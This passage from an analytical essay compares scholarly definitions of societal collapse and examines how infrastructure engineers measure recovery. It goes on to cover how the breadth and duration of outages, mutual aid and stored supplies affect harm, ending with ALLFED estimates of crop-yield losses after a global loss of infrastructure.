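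Cumming and Peterson could reply that the observer may choose what defines a system's identity, as long as the choice is explicit. An analyst who defines the energy system by its oil companies and pipelines will find that it collapsed, while one who defines it as whatever supplies homes and factories with energy will find that it survived. Cumming and Peterson regarded this flexibility as an advantage, and noted that the loss of a society's waterworks might be a collapse to someone studying infrastructure but not to someone studying its social norms. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since Steel and colleagues themselves described the end of the fossil fuel industry as the collapse of one industry, with many benefits for everyone else. But letting the observer choose also means that two people can apply the same four criteria to the same blackout and reach opposite conclusions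 without either making a mistake.

### Loss of collective capacity

Steel and colleagues defined collapse as a reduction of collective capacity that results in a "pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality". They started from the image of a collapsed house, which no longer shelters anyone, is damaged in every room, and would have to be rebuilt before its owners could live there again. A society's collective capacity is its material and organisational ability to provide services such as food, housing and security. A society has collapsed when so many of its systems have failed that it cannot meet its population's basic needs.

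"Pervasive" means that the loss affects most of the population. "Difficult to reverse" excludes short interruptions, such as Steel and colleagues' example of a three-day power cut after a storm. A loss may be hard to reverse because nobody will pay to rebuild, the economy can no longer support rebuilding, the people have scattered, or they are fighting one another. The definition sets no limit on speed, since a collapse can take a century or more. An earlier version, in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, required a "steep decline" in these capacities.

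Collapse depends on whether a society can meet people's needs, which may differ from whether it does. A government that deliberately starves a minority has committed an atrocity, but the country's farms and railways can still feed everyone. Whether capacity is sufficient also depends on the size of the population. If a farming system that fed a million people can now feed only 100,000, Steel and colleagues would say it has collapsed, even though it would be adequate for a smaller society.

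This definition correctly excludes the earlier counterexamples. A successful switch to renewable energy is not a collapse, because people still have energy, and neither is a simplification that leaves them fed and safe. The definition can also describe how problems in one system spread to others. In Florida, for example, banks usually require property insurance before they will lend on a house. If insurers left the state, house sales and prices would fall, and local governments, which depend heavily on property taxes, would lose revenue. This would not make a general collapse inevitable, and the state government has already stepped in several times to keep insurance available.

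The definition is somewhat imprecise. A society would qualify if 55 percent of its people had permanently lost their water supply, but not if 45 percent had. Steel and colleagues gave no figure for how long a loss must last or how much it must cost to repair before it counts as hard to reverse. They also left some room for argument about which needs are basic. They quoted a list by the French politician Yves Cochet (2011) that includes energy and transport as well as water, food, housing, clothing and security. Using that list would identify more collapses than counting only food, shelter and security.

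### Did the famous collapses happen?

Some archaeologists doubt that the best-known examples were collapses. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited a 2010 book that answered Diamond case by case. They argued that collapse is rare if it means the end of a social order and its people, and that scholars often confuse deep social change with extinction. *The human experience of social transformation* reports that archaeologists now often avoid the word "collapse" or define it cautiously, partly because they keep finding that populations continued past the supposed end of a culture. Many prefer "reorganisation" or "transformation".

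Middleton took a middle position, arguing that states and empires do collapse but the civilisations around them mostly do not. The Classic Maya kingdoms and the palaces of Late Bronze Age Greece disappeared, but Maya and Greek people and much of their culture continued. He criticised McAnany and Yoffee for seeming to imply that collapse almost never happens, even though political collapse is common in history. He also warned that a neutral word such as "transition" can hide the horrors people suffered.

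Part of this dispute is about scale. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* argues that a local collapse can also be a reorganisation on a larger scale. Angkor, the capital of the Khmer Empire in Southeast Asia, declined in the 15th century, but the Thai kingdoms took over some of its architectural knowledge and religion. This continuity would have done little to help people living in Angkor.

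The Maya case shows that settling the rest of the dispute requires knowing whether people died or moved away. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo summarised the two sides. Some researchers argue that drought, poor soil and other pressures caused key Maya regions to collapse from about 800, and cite the loss of population. Others argue that only a class of warring divine kings fell. Both sides agree that the kings lost most of their power, so they disagree about what happened to everyone else. If most of the missing people died of hunger, disease and war, the society had lost its capacity to meet their needs, whereas if most of them left for better land, they were adapting.

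The evidence does not clearly favour either side. According to E-International Relations, the crew of the Spanish ships that reached Yucatán in 1517 saw a large Maya town from the sea, so Maya society had not died out. But Yucatán is in the north, and the cities that emptied were mostly in the southern lowlands. The size of the loss there is also uncertain, because some of the missing 90 percent may have moved to the countryside and lived in wooden houses that rotted away, leaving little for archaeologists to find.

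### Who gained from past collapses

Kemp makes a different criticism of the traditional accounts, that they mostly record what collapse was like for the rich. Until printing was invented, officials and aristocrats did most of the writing, and palaces and grand tombs survive much better than farmhouses. He calls the societies that built these palaces and tombs "Goliaths", collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. When a Goliath fell, its rulers lost nearly everything, but its peasants may have seen little change except that they no longer paid taxes to it.

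Egypt at the end of the Old Kingdom, around 2181 BC, is one of Kemp's main examples. A provincial governor named Ankhtifi had his tomb inscribed with the claim that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children. Kemp accepts that there was probably a drought and more conflict, but reports little archaeological evidence of mass starvation or cannibalism. The tombs of ordinary people became richer and more common in this period. A collection of poems about the same events, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, contains more complaints about the poor now owning beds and tombs than about war and famine.

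This evidence supports the modest conclusion in Kemp's book that many collapses may have been a net benefit for many citizens, but that others brought mass displacement, violence and large-scale loss of life. In *Collapse for the 99%*, a podcast interview with Kemp, Donald introduced the findings with the broader claim that collapse "has historically benefited the 99%". Effects varied even within a single collapse. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who lived to 60 would have seen towns, coins and soldiers disappear, while an aristocrat in southern France in the same years might have noticed only a change in who collected his taxes.

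Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, largely because people now depend far more on the systems that would fail. About 90 percent of the Roman Empire's people were rural farmers, whereas more than half of humanity now lives in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest. An average European uses around 230,000 calories of energy a day, including food, heating, electricity and construction, compared with about 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and growing them now relies on fossil fuels. Unlike the empires that collapsed in the past, states today also have around 10,000 nuclear warheads.

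The argument from dependence is persuasive about the immediate harm, but it doesn't show whether people could rebuild. A Roman farmer who lost his emperor still had a field and a well, but someone on the twentieth floor of a tower block needs electric pumps to get water. Dependence also makes Somalia a limited guide to richer countries, because many Somalis in 1991 were herders or farmers who had never relied on a national grid.

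### A country without a grid for a year

Suppose a country's national grid fails and engineers take a year to restore it. During that year, the government continues to collect taxes and run the courts and police. Lorries still deliver food, and diesel generators keep water pumps and clinics working for most people. Whether this society has collapsed depends on the definition.

| Definition | Has the society collapsed? | Main reason |
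|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Probably not | The government and most social roles survive |
| Diamond | Arguably | Economic complexity falls drastically across the country, but a year may be too short |
| Renfrew | No | The central administration and the elite remain |
| Kemp and colleagues | No | The state has neither failed nor broken up |
| Butzer and Endfield | Only if it changes permanently | The effects must be long-term |
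| Cumming and Peterson | No | The country keeps its identity, and the effects do not outlast a generation |
| Steel and colleagues | Probably not | Most people still have food, water, shelter and security |

Tainter's answer could change if factories, offices and universities stayed shut and most specialists had to take simpler work. Butzer and Endfield's answer would depend on what happened after the power came back. If industry had moved abroad and the cities never refilled, a historian fifty years later might call the outage the start of a collapse, but nobody could have known this during the year itself. Steel and colleagues' answer depends partly on how many items on Cochet's list a society must fail to provide. A country where most people lack energy might qualify if one is enough, but this country does not qualify if the definition requires most of them.

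The electricity system, as distinct from the society that uses it, probably collapsed by Steel and colleagues' definition, because it could not perform its basic function for most of its users and took a year to repair. It is less clear whether it collapsed by Cumming and Peterson's definition. A year is far longer than an ordinary outage, so the effects might count as lasting, but if the same company restarts the same power stations, the system has kept its identity.

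Now suppose the generators run out of fuel in the second month, and most people have no safe water for the rest of the year, but the police still patrol and the government still controls the whole country. Steel and colleagues would have good reason to call this a collapse, since the society can no longer meet a basic need for most of its people and has no easy way to restore it. Kemp and colleagues would not call it a collapse until the state failed or broke apart. For judging infrastructure failures, this counts against any definition that requires the state to fall, because a government can stay in office long after most people have lost safe water.

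## Recovery as resilience engineers measure it

Engineers measure recovery by plotting, hour by hour, how much service people receive before, during and after a disruption. This plot, called a resilience curve, is the most common model of recovery in infrastructure research. It can describe a long outage precisely, but several of the scores calculated from it make sense only if service eventually returns.

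### The resilience curve

*Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) traces the resilience curve to a 2003 paper on earthquakes by the engineer Michel Bruneau and his colleagues. The horizontal axis is time, and the vertical axis is the service level, Q(t), as a percentage of normal. Q(t) stays at 100 until an earthquake or storm reduces it at time t0. It rises as crews make repairs and returns to 100 at time t1. Bruneau and his colleagues drew the fall as instantaneous and the recovery as roughly a straight line, so the area representing lost service is roughly a triangle.

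They measured the loss by the area of that triangle, or of whatever shape lies between the curve and the 100 percent line:

R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t0 to t1

The integral adds up the missing percentage of service over the whole disruption. If time is measured in days, the score is in percent-days, and lower is better. Suppose an earthquake cuts a city's water supply by 60 percent and crews restore it at a steady rate over 20 days. The average shortfall is 30 percent, so the score is 600 percent-days. By comparison, the Iberian blackout would have scored only about 67 percent-days even if all of Spain had been without electricity for the full 16 hours.

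### What counts as 100 percent

Researchers have to decide what to measure and what level to treat as normal before they can draw a resilience curve. Poulin and Kane reviewed 273 publications and found that researchers often didn't explain these choices.

The publications measured performance in three ways. Most measured availability, which is how much of the system works, such as the number of connected customers or usable port cranes. Others measured productivity, which is how much service people receive compared with what they need, or quality, such as travel time or water purity. Poulin and Kane recommended productivity as the usual starting point because infrastructure exists to supply people. Availability is popular mainly because it is easier to model.

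The choice of measure can greatly change the result. One study in the review compared two measures for a water system, the number of customers served and the water level in the tanks, and noted that they can diverge. If the pumps stop and the tanks drain over two days, the share of customers served stays at 100 percent until the taps run dry, while the water level falls from the first hour.

The definition of normal matters just as much. Most studies used a fixed reference, usually the level before the disaster. Some used a baseline that follows ordinary daily or seasonal demand, and a few used a target that changes in response to the disaster. Three years after Hurricane Katrina, some areas had only half as many electricity customers as before. Their recovery had stalled at 50 percent when measured against a fixed reference. If the utility excluded customers it had permanently lost, as some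 researchers do, it could report a full recovery. Excluding them is reasonable for a company deciding where to send repair crews, since abandoned houses don't need power. But it would be a misleading measure of whether a community recovered, because the result would improve whenever a family left permanently. Another study in the review found a similar effect in a water system, where evacuations reduced demand and raised performance in the short term but held back the long-term recovery.

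Measuring a recovery against a growth trend can make it look worse than it was. *Global Renewable Energy Infrastructure Resilience Under Climate Risks* lists four paths that infrastructure can follow after a disaster, one of which is "No recovery". On this path, infrastructure stays below its earlier growth trend because strained public finances and costlier borrowing hold down investment for years. Suppose a country's grid had been growing by 3 percent a year, and after a disaster it takes ten years to regain its old size. It is then at only 74 percent of the trend, but this would not be considered a collapse.

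Analysts who want one curve for several services also have to decide how to combine them. One team in Poulin and Kane's review gave electricity twice the weight of water, and another gave it nine times the weight but acknowledged that the choice needed more research. The result also depends on whether analysts average the services or multiply them. If a city has full electricity, fuel and telephone service but no water, averaging the four gives 75 percent and multiplying them gives zero. Zero is closer to the truth if people cannot get water any other way, but multiplication would also give zero if the only failed service were one that people could easily do without.

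### Outages with the same score

A total outage lasting 10 days and a 10 percent shortfall lasting 100 days both score 1,000 percent-days (100 × 10 and 10 × 100). If the service is water, people in a city with the total outage need emergency supplies within days, while people in a city with the shortfall may only have to stop watering their gardens. The score does not reflect this difference in severity. *Impact of the Ripple Effect*, a simulation study of container ports, also notes that curves with different shapes and recovery times can produce identical scores.

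Suppose two cities have total outages, one about to end on day 10 and the other permanent. On day 10, both have lost 1,000 percent-days of service, and their curves are identical. The formula cannot distinguish them at that point because it requires t1, the time of recovery, which is not yet known in the first city and does not exist in the second.

| Outage | Score on day 10 | Final score | Final score, counting only the area below 50% service |
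|---|---|---|---|
| Total, lasting 10 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10% shortfall, lasting 100 days | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total, permanent | 1,000 | No limit | No limit |
| 1% shortfall, permanent | 10 | No limit | 0 |

Waiting longer solves only part of the problem. A permanent outage eventually scores higher than any temporary one, but so does a permanent 1 percent shortfall, which passes 1,000 in less than three years. A very high score can therefore mean either a ruined system or a slightly smaller one.

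Engineers know about these weaknesses and have proposed several corrections. One is to count only the area below a critical level of service, as in the last column of the table. This separates severe outages from mild ones if the analyst has a good reason for choosing that level. *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves* (Yeligeti, Gils and colleagues, 2025) also includes a critical threshold in its score, which is designed for curves without the usual neat shape. But on day 10 the temporary and permanent total outages have both scored 500, so a threshold cannot distinguish them.

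Another correction is to divide the service people received by the service they would normally have received. If the calculation covers only the period of disruption, the 10-day total outage scores 0 and the 10 percent shortfall scores 0.9, which separates them. But a total outage of ten years would also score 0. If the calculation covers a fixed period of one year, the permanent outage scores 0, but the 10-day outage and the 10 percent shortfall both score about 0.97. The analyst also has to wait a year for the answer or rely on a forecast.

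Poulin and Kane pointed out a simpler flaw in recovery time, which is undefined if the system never fully recovers. Some researchers avoid this by measuring only until the system reaches a lower level, such as 95 percent of normal passenger numbers on public transport. Others stop measuring on a set date, which leaves out any recovery after that date.

Averaging can hide a permanent failure. Researchers often simulate the same disaster hundreds of times and plot the mean service level on each day. Poulin and Kane warned that the resulting curve may not match any of the simulated outcomes. Suppose service returns fully on day 10 in nine runs out of ten and never returns in the tenth. From day 10 onwards, the average stays at 90 percent, which looks like a mild permanent shortage, although no run had one. This is probably the most serious error for research on collapse, which is mainly concerned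 with the runs where service never returns.

### The case against the curve

Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019) argued in *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* that better scores would not be enough because the curve itself is the wrong model. They objected that researchers rarely use it to map real crises and mostly use it to illustrate ideas or display simulation results, so it has not been validated in practice.

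They tested it on the February 2017 crisis at Oroville Dam in California. The dam's main spillway had broken up, and the reservoir rose until water poured over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below began to erode, and the authorities told about 188,000 people to leave. Operators then sent more water down the broken main spillway, which lowered the lake and ended the immediate danger.

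Eisenberg and colleagues drew several resilience curves for these events and found that the scores depended on the timescale and on whether they measured water storage or water release. The reservoir was more than full when the danger was greatest, so a curve of stored water would have shown no shortfall. More importantly, they objected that the curves concealed the decisions that saved the dam. *Risk and Resilience at the Oroville Dam*, a 2018 case study, also credits adaptive decision-making with averting the disaster, and finds that earlier analyses largely overlooked it and focused on engineering and maintenance faults.

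*Resilience in Infrastructure Systems* (Alderson, 2025) described this problem as confusing process with outcome. A curve shows that service came back, but not what people did to restore it, how much effort it took or which actions helped. Two power companies might have identical five-day recovery curves even if one used a tenth of its spare transformers and the other used all of them. The second company would be far less prepared for another storm the following week.

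Simulated curves are also limited by the assumptions built into them. In *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019) distinguished situational surprises, which are rare but fit people's understanding of a system, from fundamental surprises, which contradict it. They argued that a model cannot adapt to a fundamental surprise until its makers revise its assumptions. If a modeller assumes that crews will always have enough parts and fuel, every simulated curve will return to 100 percent. Those curves are weak evidence that the real system would recover, because the assumption guarantees that result.

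### What the curve is good for

Engineers can reply that the curve suits the planning problems it was made for. Suppose a storm brings down two power lines, one supplying 60 percent of a town and the other 40 percent. The town has one crew, which needs two days to repair each line. If the crew repairs the larger line first, the town loses all its power for two days and 40 percent for two more, a total of 280 percent-days. Repairing the smaller line first brings the total to 320 percent-days. Both plans take four days, so recovery time alone would not show that repairing the larger line first is better.

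Poulin and Kane's review supports much of the reply, although it was not written to answer this critique. They considered the curve useful for choosing the order of repairs, comparing designs and reviewing past disasters, as long as nobody mistakes a single score for resilience itself. They also cited studies that applied it to real events, including the 2003 blackout in Italy, Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 earthquake in Japan, although they agreed that simulations are vastly more common.

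*Measuring the Resilience of Infrastructure Systems* (Willis, 2016) gives another reason to keep the curve without relying on it for everything. No single set of measurements can support every decision. A national government may want to know how an outage would affect the economy, while a refinery operator may need to know how many spare parts are in stock and what backup power is available.

The reply is convincing for planning problems in which every option leads to recovery and only the cost differs. It does not justify using the curve as a test for collapse, where the main uncertainty is whether service will return at all.

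### Woods's four concepts

The critics want engineers to treat recovery as one kind of resilience among several. Eisenberg (2025) proposed measuring it alongside three others, each with its own metrics. The scheme comes from the systems engineer David Woods, whose *Four concepts for resilience* (2015) sorted the many uses of the word into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

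The resilience curve measures rebound, which is a return to the previous level of function after a failure. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of repair crews ready to travel to wherever equipment has failed. Robustness is the ability to keep working under stresses that designers anticipated. His example is power lines on composite poles, which can survive disasters. Rebound and robustness can conflict because composite poles cost more than wooden ones and are harder to replace once they break.

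Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch beyond normal limits when something unexpected happens. The operators at Oroville showed this ability when they kept the reservoir under control by using a spillway that had already failed. This is a better example than Eisenberg's backup generator, because anyone who buys a generator has already anticipated a blackout.

Brittleness, the opposite of graceful extensibility, is a sudden fall in performance when events push a system past its limits. Woods explained in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that the danger grows as a system approaches saturation, when current problems use up all its capacity to respond. Suppose a power company's crews can repair 50 faults a day. At 40 new faults a day, they keep up with some time to spare. At 60, the backlog grows by ten a day, and nobody is free to deal with the next emergency.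 If each fault affects only a few houses, the resilience curve will barely move for the first week, even though the company has no spare repair capacity.

Sustained adaptability is the capacity to keep adapting to changing conditions and repeated surprises. Eisenberg suggested microgrids, small local grids that can support new functions. Installing one shows only that a power company has adapted once. To keep adapting, the company would also have to retain the engineers, money and authority to redesign the system again.

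### Engineering and ecological resilience

Ecologists have distinguished speed of recovery from the ability to survive a shock since C. S. Holling did so in 1973. In 1996 he named the two properties engineering resilience and ecological resilience. *A shared future* defines engineering resilience as the time an ecosystem takes to return to a steady state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance the system can absorb while keeping its main functions, structure, identity and feedbacks. Beyond that amount, it shifts to a different state.

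*Improving social resilience amid the COVID-19 epidemic* points out that engineering resilience assumes the system has only one stable state. The only uncertainty is then how quickly the system will return to it. Ecological resilience allows for another state in which the system could remain.

A system can have high engineering resilience, meaning it recovers quickly from small disruptions, and still be unable to recover from a larger one. Imagine a town whose water company pays for repairs out of customers' bills. After each small flood, a few families leave, the company fixes the pipes within days, and the families return. Then a larger flood drives out half the customers. The company has to double its prices or neglect its pipes, and either choice drives out more people. The quick recoveries from small floods didn't show how close the town was to this point.

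Infrastructure researchers borrowed the word "resilience" from ecology but mostly use it in the engineering sense. *Adapting the CIERA framework to assess road infrastructure resilience to climate-related events* credits Holling with the idea of resilience as the amount of stress a system can withstand while keeping its integrity, but reports that most definitions now refer to a quick return to normal, measured by the time taken. Baum defines a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds civilization's capacity to remain in the same general state, which is much closer to the ecological sense.

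### Which concepts allow for a point of no return

Rebound and engineering resilience both measure how fast or how completely a system returns, so using either one assumes recovery. An analyst can record a permanent loss on a resilience curve, but only after deciding from other evidence that the loss is permanent.

Robustness does not assume recovery, but it covers only the period before a failure. An engineer may know that a power line will survive winds of up to 200 kilometres an hour without knowing whether anyone could rebuild it if stronger winds brought it down. Graceful extensibility also includes the limit at which performance suddenly collapses, but a system may pass this limit only temporarily. A hospital emergency department with more patients than it can treat may be working normally again two days later.

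Sustained adaptability is the most useful of Woods's four concepts for thinking about permanent loss. A society that has lost one technology can find another way to meet its needs if it can still adapt, but without that ability it may be unable to replace anything. The concept includes no threshold for how much adaptability a society can lose before recovery becomes impossible.

Ecological resilience can express a point of no return most directly, because it includes a shift to another state from which the system may not come back by itself. People can sometimes reverse such a shift with enough money and labour. A shift may also be harmless, as when a region switches permanently from a central grid to local solar power that meets its people's needs.

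## Breadth and duration: outside help and stored supplies

The money and labour needed to reverse a severe failure often come from places that have not failed, and people live on stored supplies until that help arrives. A wider failure is worse largely because fewer places are able to help, and a longer one largely because supplies run out.

### Mutual aid

Power companies in the United States have standing mutual aid agreements to lend one another crews and equipment after a disaster. When Hurricane Sandy cut power across the Northeast in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came to help, some from as far away as California and Canada. The agreements work because a storm rarely damages every company's network at once.

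Mutual aid becomes less useful as a failure affects more regions. A hypothetical country has ten equal regions, each with 1,000 repair workers. A disaster leaves 100,000 worker-days of repairs in every region it hits, and each undamaged region can lend half its workers.

| Regions hit | Workers available in each damaged region | Days to repair | Total days without power, added across regions |
|---|---|---|---|
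| 1 | 5,500 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 33 | 67 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 67 | 333 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

A disaster that hits all ten regions affects ten times as many people as a disaster that hits one, but the total time without power is 55 times as long. Harm grows faster than the number of people affected because people wait longer for repairs, on average, when more regions lose power.

In this example, the failure of the last region lengthens repairs by only five days, from 95 to 100. A real failure could get worse much more abruptly at that point, because crews need fuel, food and spare parts as well as time. If the tenth region has the only working refinery, its loss could stop repairs everywhere. So a failure that affects every region can differ in kind from a smaller one, but only if the damaged regions need something they cannot produce themselves.

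The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of executives and public officials that advises the president, defines a catastrophic power outage as an event beyond modern experience that "exhausts or exceeds mutual aid capabilities" (*Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, 2018). Such an outage lasts several weeks to months because of physical damage, covers multiple states or regions, and affects tens of millions of people. It also degrades water, communications, transport, health care and financial services.

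The 2025 Iberian blackout affected enough people to meet this definition, but it lasted only hours and neighbouring grids could help. After Hurricane Maria in September 2017, nearly all of Puerto Rico lost power and the last customers waited about 11 months to get it back, but only about 3.3 million people lived there. The mainland had plenty of repair crews, but outside help came too late to prevent a very long outage. The island's power company did not ask other utilities for mutual aid until about six weeks after the storm, and heavy equipment had to come by sea.

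Not everyone uses NIAC's definition. The National Governors Association reports that each state defines a prolonged and widespread outage according to its own circumstances. Among other features, it says, these outages typically last multiple weeks, cover a wide area and leave a high percentage of customers without power. The percentage matters because neighbours can also provide outside help. If four households in ten still have electricity, the other six can charge phones, refrigerate medicine and cook at a neighbour's home.

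A catastrophic outage by NIAC's definition is still much less than a collapse. It affects tens of millions of people, about 1 percent of the world's population or less, and a hospital or waterworks in a "degraded state" is still working. But a country in such an outage can no longer rely on its usual way of repairing a grid. NIAC recommended two kinds of preparation. The first was regional exercises to identify the failures that would follow as backup resources and mutual aid ran out. The second was "community enclaves", which would put critical services close together so people nearby could stay in their homes.

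### Local collapse, a broken world and global collapse

A much larger failure could weaken the countries that would otherwise send help. *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) describes three geographic scales of collapse that are useful for considering this risk. It defines collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain essential governance functions, especially security, the rule of law and the provision of necessities such as food and water. This definition gives government a larger role than the one Steel developed with other co-authors in 2024.

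In a **local collapse**, some vulnerable places collapse while civilization elsewhere largely adapts. Some researchers suggest the Syrian civil war as an example, because climate change made the kind of drought that preceded it more than twice as likely. Others dispute how much the drought contributed to the war.

In a **broken world**, a term from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, many cities and some whole countries have collapsed. Some large cities and national governments still exist, but they have their own problems, such as persistent shortages of food and water.

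In a **global collapse**, people have abandoned virtually all large cities, no functioning nation states remain, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

The three scales differ in how much of the world has collapsed and in how much outside help remains. After a local collapse, the rest of the world has food, engineers and factories to spare. Governments in a broken world might have engineers but be unwilling to send them abroad while their own cities lacked water. After a global collapse, there would be no outside help, and survivors would have to rebuild with whatever was nearby.

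Steel and colleagues acknowledged that their account of how local collapses might grow into larger ones was "somewhat speculative". Historians and archaeologists have studied only local collapses, so there is no direct evidence about the two larger kinds. The scales were also designed for climate change, which Steel and colleagues expected to act slowly, with collapse starting small and spreading over a century or more as further shocks hit the places still standing. An infrastructure failure could develop in the opposite direction. A worldwide power failure would be broadest on the first day and shrink as operators restored one region after another, so its initial breadth would be a poor guide to where it would end up on the scale.

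### Breadth across places and across services

A failure can also be broad because many services stop in the same place. A town that loses electricity, water, phones and roads together has a very broad failure in this sense, even if the town covers only a few square kilometres. Its residents can do almost nothing to help themselves, but people outside can bring in supplies or evacuate them. If a single service fails across a whole country, there may be nobody outside to help, but people can use the services that still work to work around the failure.

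Ireland had a failure of the second sort in 1970, when a labour dispute closed its main banks from 1 May to 17 November. People kept paying one another with cheques, which no bank could clear until the dispute ended. Shops and pubs cashed many of them because their owners knew which customers could probably cover them. The economy kept functioning for more than six months without most of its banking system, which is good evidence that a country can live without one important service if the others work and people find a substitute. The closure is weaker evidence about a modern payments failure, because many people now carry no cash or cheques and buy from companies that do not know them.

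A blackout is more dangerous than a bank closure because it can also disable the substitutes. Ivanov (2022) simulated blackouts in supply chains and found that their impact might depend on how the power loss spread between regions, how long it lasted, whether companies lost their suppliers and transport at the same time, and whether customers behaved irrationally. A factory can send lorries to another supplier if it loses one, or use up the parts in its warehouse if it loses its lorries. If it loses both, it has to stop when the warehouse is empty.

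Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) warns that the failure of one system could cause a devastating chain reaction, although most recorded cascades stopped quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, points out that spare equipment, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures can contain a disruption even in a highly connected system. Anyone predicting a chain reaction has to explain why these safeguards would fail too.

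### How long supplies last

It is hard to judge how serious an outage is from its length without knowing how long people can manage on their stored supplies, which may last anywhere from hours to months.

Phone networks have some of the smallest reserves. In 2007 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule requiring 8 hours of backup power at mobile phone masts, but it never took effect. California now requires 72 hours in areas with a high risk of wildfire. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside support, although they don't have to store that much fuel. Water plants can often last longer. The Ten States Standards, a set of design rules used mainly around the Great Lakes, call for enough space to store at least 30 days of treatment chemicals. World food reserves would last four to seven months, but most shops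 hold only a few days' supply of fresh food.

The table shows what would be left of these stocks if nobody delivered any more and people used them at the normal rate.

| Stock | How long it lasts | After a 3-day outage | After a 6-week outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone mast batteries | 8 hours | Empty | Empty |
| Hospital generator fuel | 96 hours | A quarter left | Empty |
| Water treatment chemicals | 30 days | 27 days left | Empty |
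| World food reserves | 4 to 7 months | Nearly full | About 2½ to 5½ months left |

By this measure, a three-day outage is very long for a phone network but negligible for the world's grain stores. The figures are design targets or averages, so any particular hospital or waterworks may have much more or much less in reserve.

Running out of the smallest stocks can also prevent people from using the larger ones. A region might have half a year's grain in silos, but somebody has to order it, mill it and drive it to the cities. If phones stop working on the first day and filling stations cannot pump fuel without electricity, people could go hungry with most of the grain still in storage. An estimate of total food reserves therefore gives an upper limit on how long people could eat.

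Deliveries can extend these times indefinitely. A hospital with four days of fuel can run its generators for months if a tanker comes every three days. In a local outage, the tanker comes from the next county. In a wide one, every hospital, waterworks and phone company may be calling the same few suppliers. A wider failure can therefore shorten the time each stock lasts, even if everyone has stored as much as before.

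Stored supplies are most valuable when people can use the time they provide to develop a replacement. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines what would happen if farming stopped altogether but industry survived. It focuses on the United States, partly because the country has much more stored food per person than most others, which would give its factories longer to scale up production of alternative foods before people ran out. An infrastructure failure would do nearly the opposite, leaving the fields intact but stopping the factories.

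Restoring power before the food runs out could keep hardship from becoming famine. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, predicted that a cyberattack on the US grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. They also considered a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can destroy electronics. If recovery took a year, the pulse could cause widespread famine.

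Blouin and colleagues' model links the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. This check is reasonable support for the model's predictions about short outages. It is much weaker support for predictions about a year without electricity, because the worst of the blackouts lasted about a week and the rest of the world still had power.

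### Global catastrophic infrastructure loss

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to prevent famine after global catastrophes, has examined a failure that is both worldwide and long-lasting, which it calls global catastrophic infrastructure loss. In this scenario, electricity grids fail around the world, and most industry stops with them. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* names four possible causes: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home.

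ALLFED says the probabilities of these events are unclear, and considers even a solar storm like the one in 1859 unlikely to cause such a loss directly. Cyberattacks on infrastructure have so far been small by comparison, but ALLFED expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what the scenario would do to harvests. They studied wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which together provide 57 percent of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator and compared each cell's yield with its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while controlling for climate and soil. The statistical model has the form

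ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where μ is the expected yield, each x is an input or a local condition, and each β is the strength of its effect. Because the model uses the logarithm of yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation would cut a yield by 40 percent and losing machinery would cut it by 20 percent, losing both would leave 48 percent of the original yield (0.6 × 0.8).

The researchers then reduced the inputs in two phases. In the first year, farmers would still have fuel for their tractors, but fertiliser factories and irrigation that needed powered pumps would stop. Farmers would have about 12 percent of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, from unused stocks, and the researchers assumed a similar share of pesticides. From the second year on, all these stocks would be gone. Farmers would have to work the land with cattle, at one animal for every 5 hectares, and the animals'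 manure would be the only fertiliser in the model.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans would do relatively well in the first year because they can take nitrogen from the air, but their yields would fall a lot once tractors stop running. The regions that farm most intensively would suffer most. In the second phase, yields would fall by almost 48 percent in North America and Oceania, and by up to 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs, the average fall would be about 26 percent across the two phases.

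The first-year results depend heavily on rationing. Moersdorf and colleagues used an estimate that the world's above-ground fuel stocks include diesel equal to 147 million tonnes of oil. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel would last about 16 months if farmers got all of it. The world normally burns that much diesel in five or six weeks, by a rough calculation. Governments would have to stop almost everyone except farmers from using it while much of their own communications and transport was failing.

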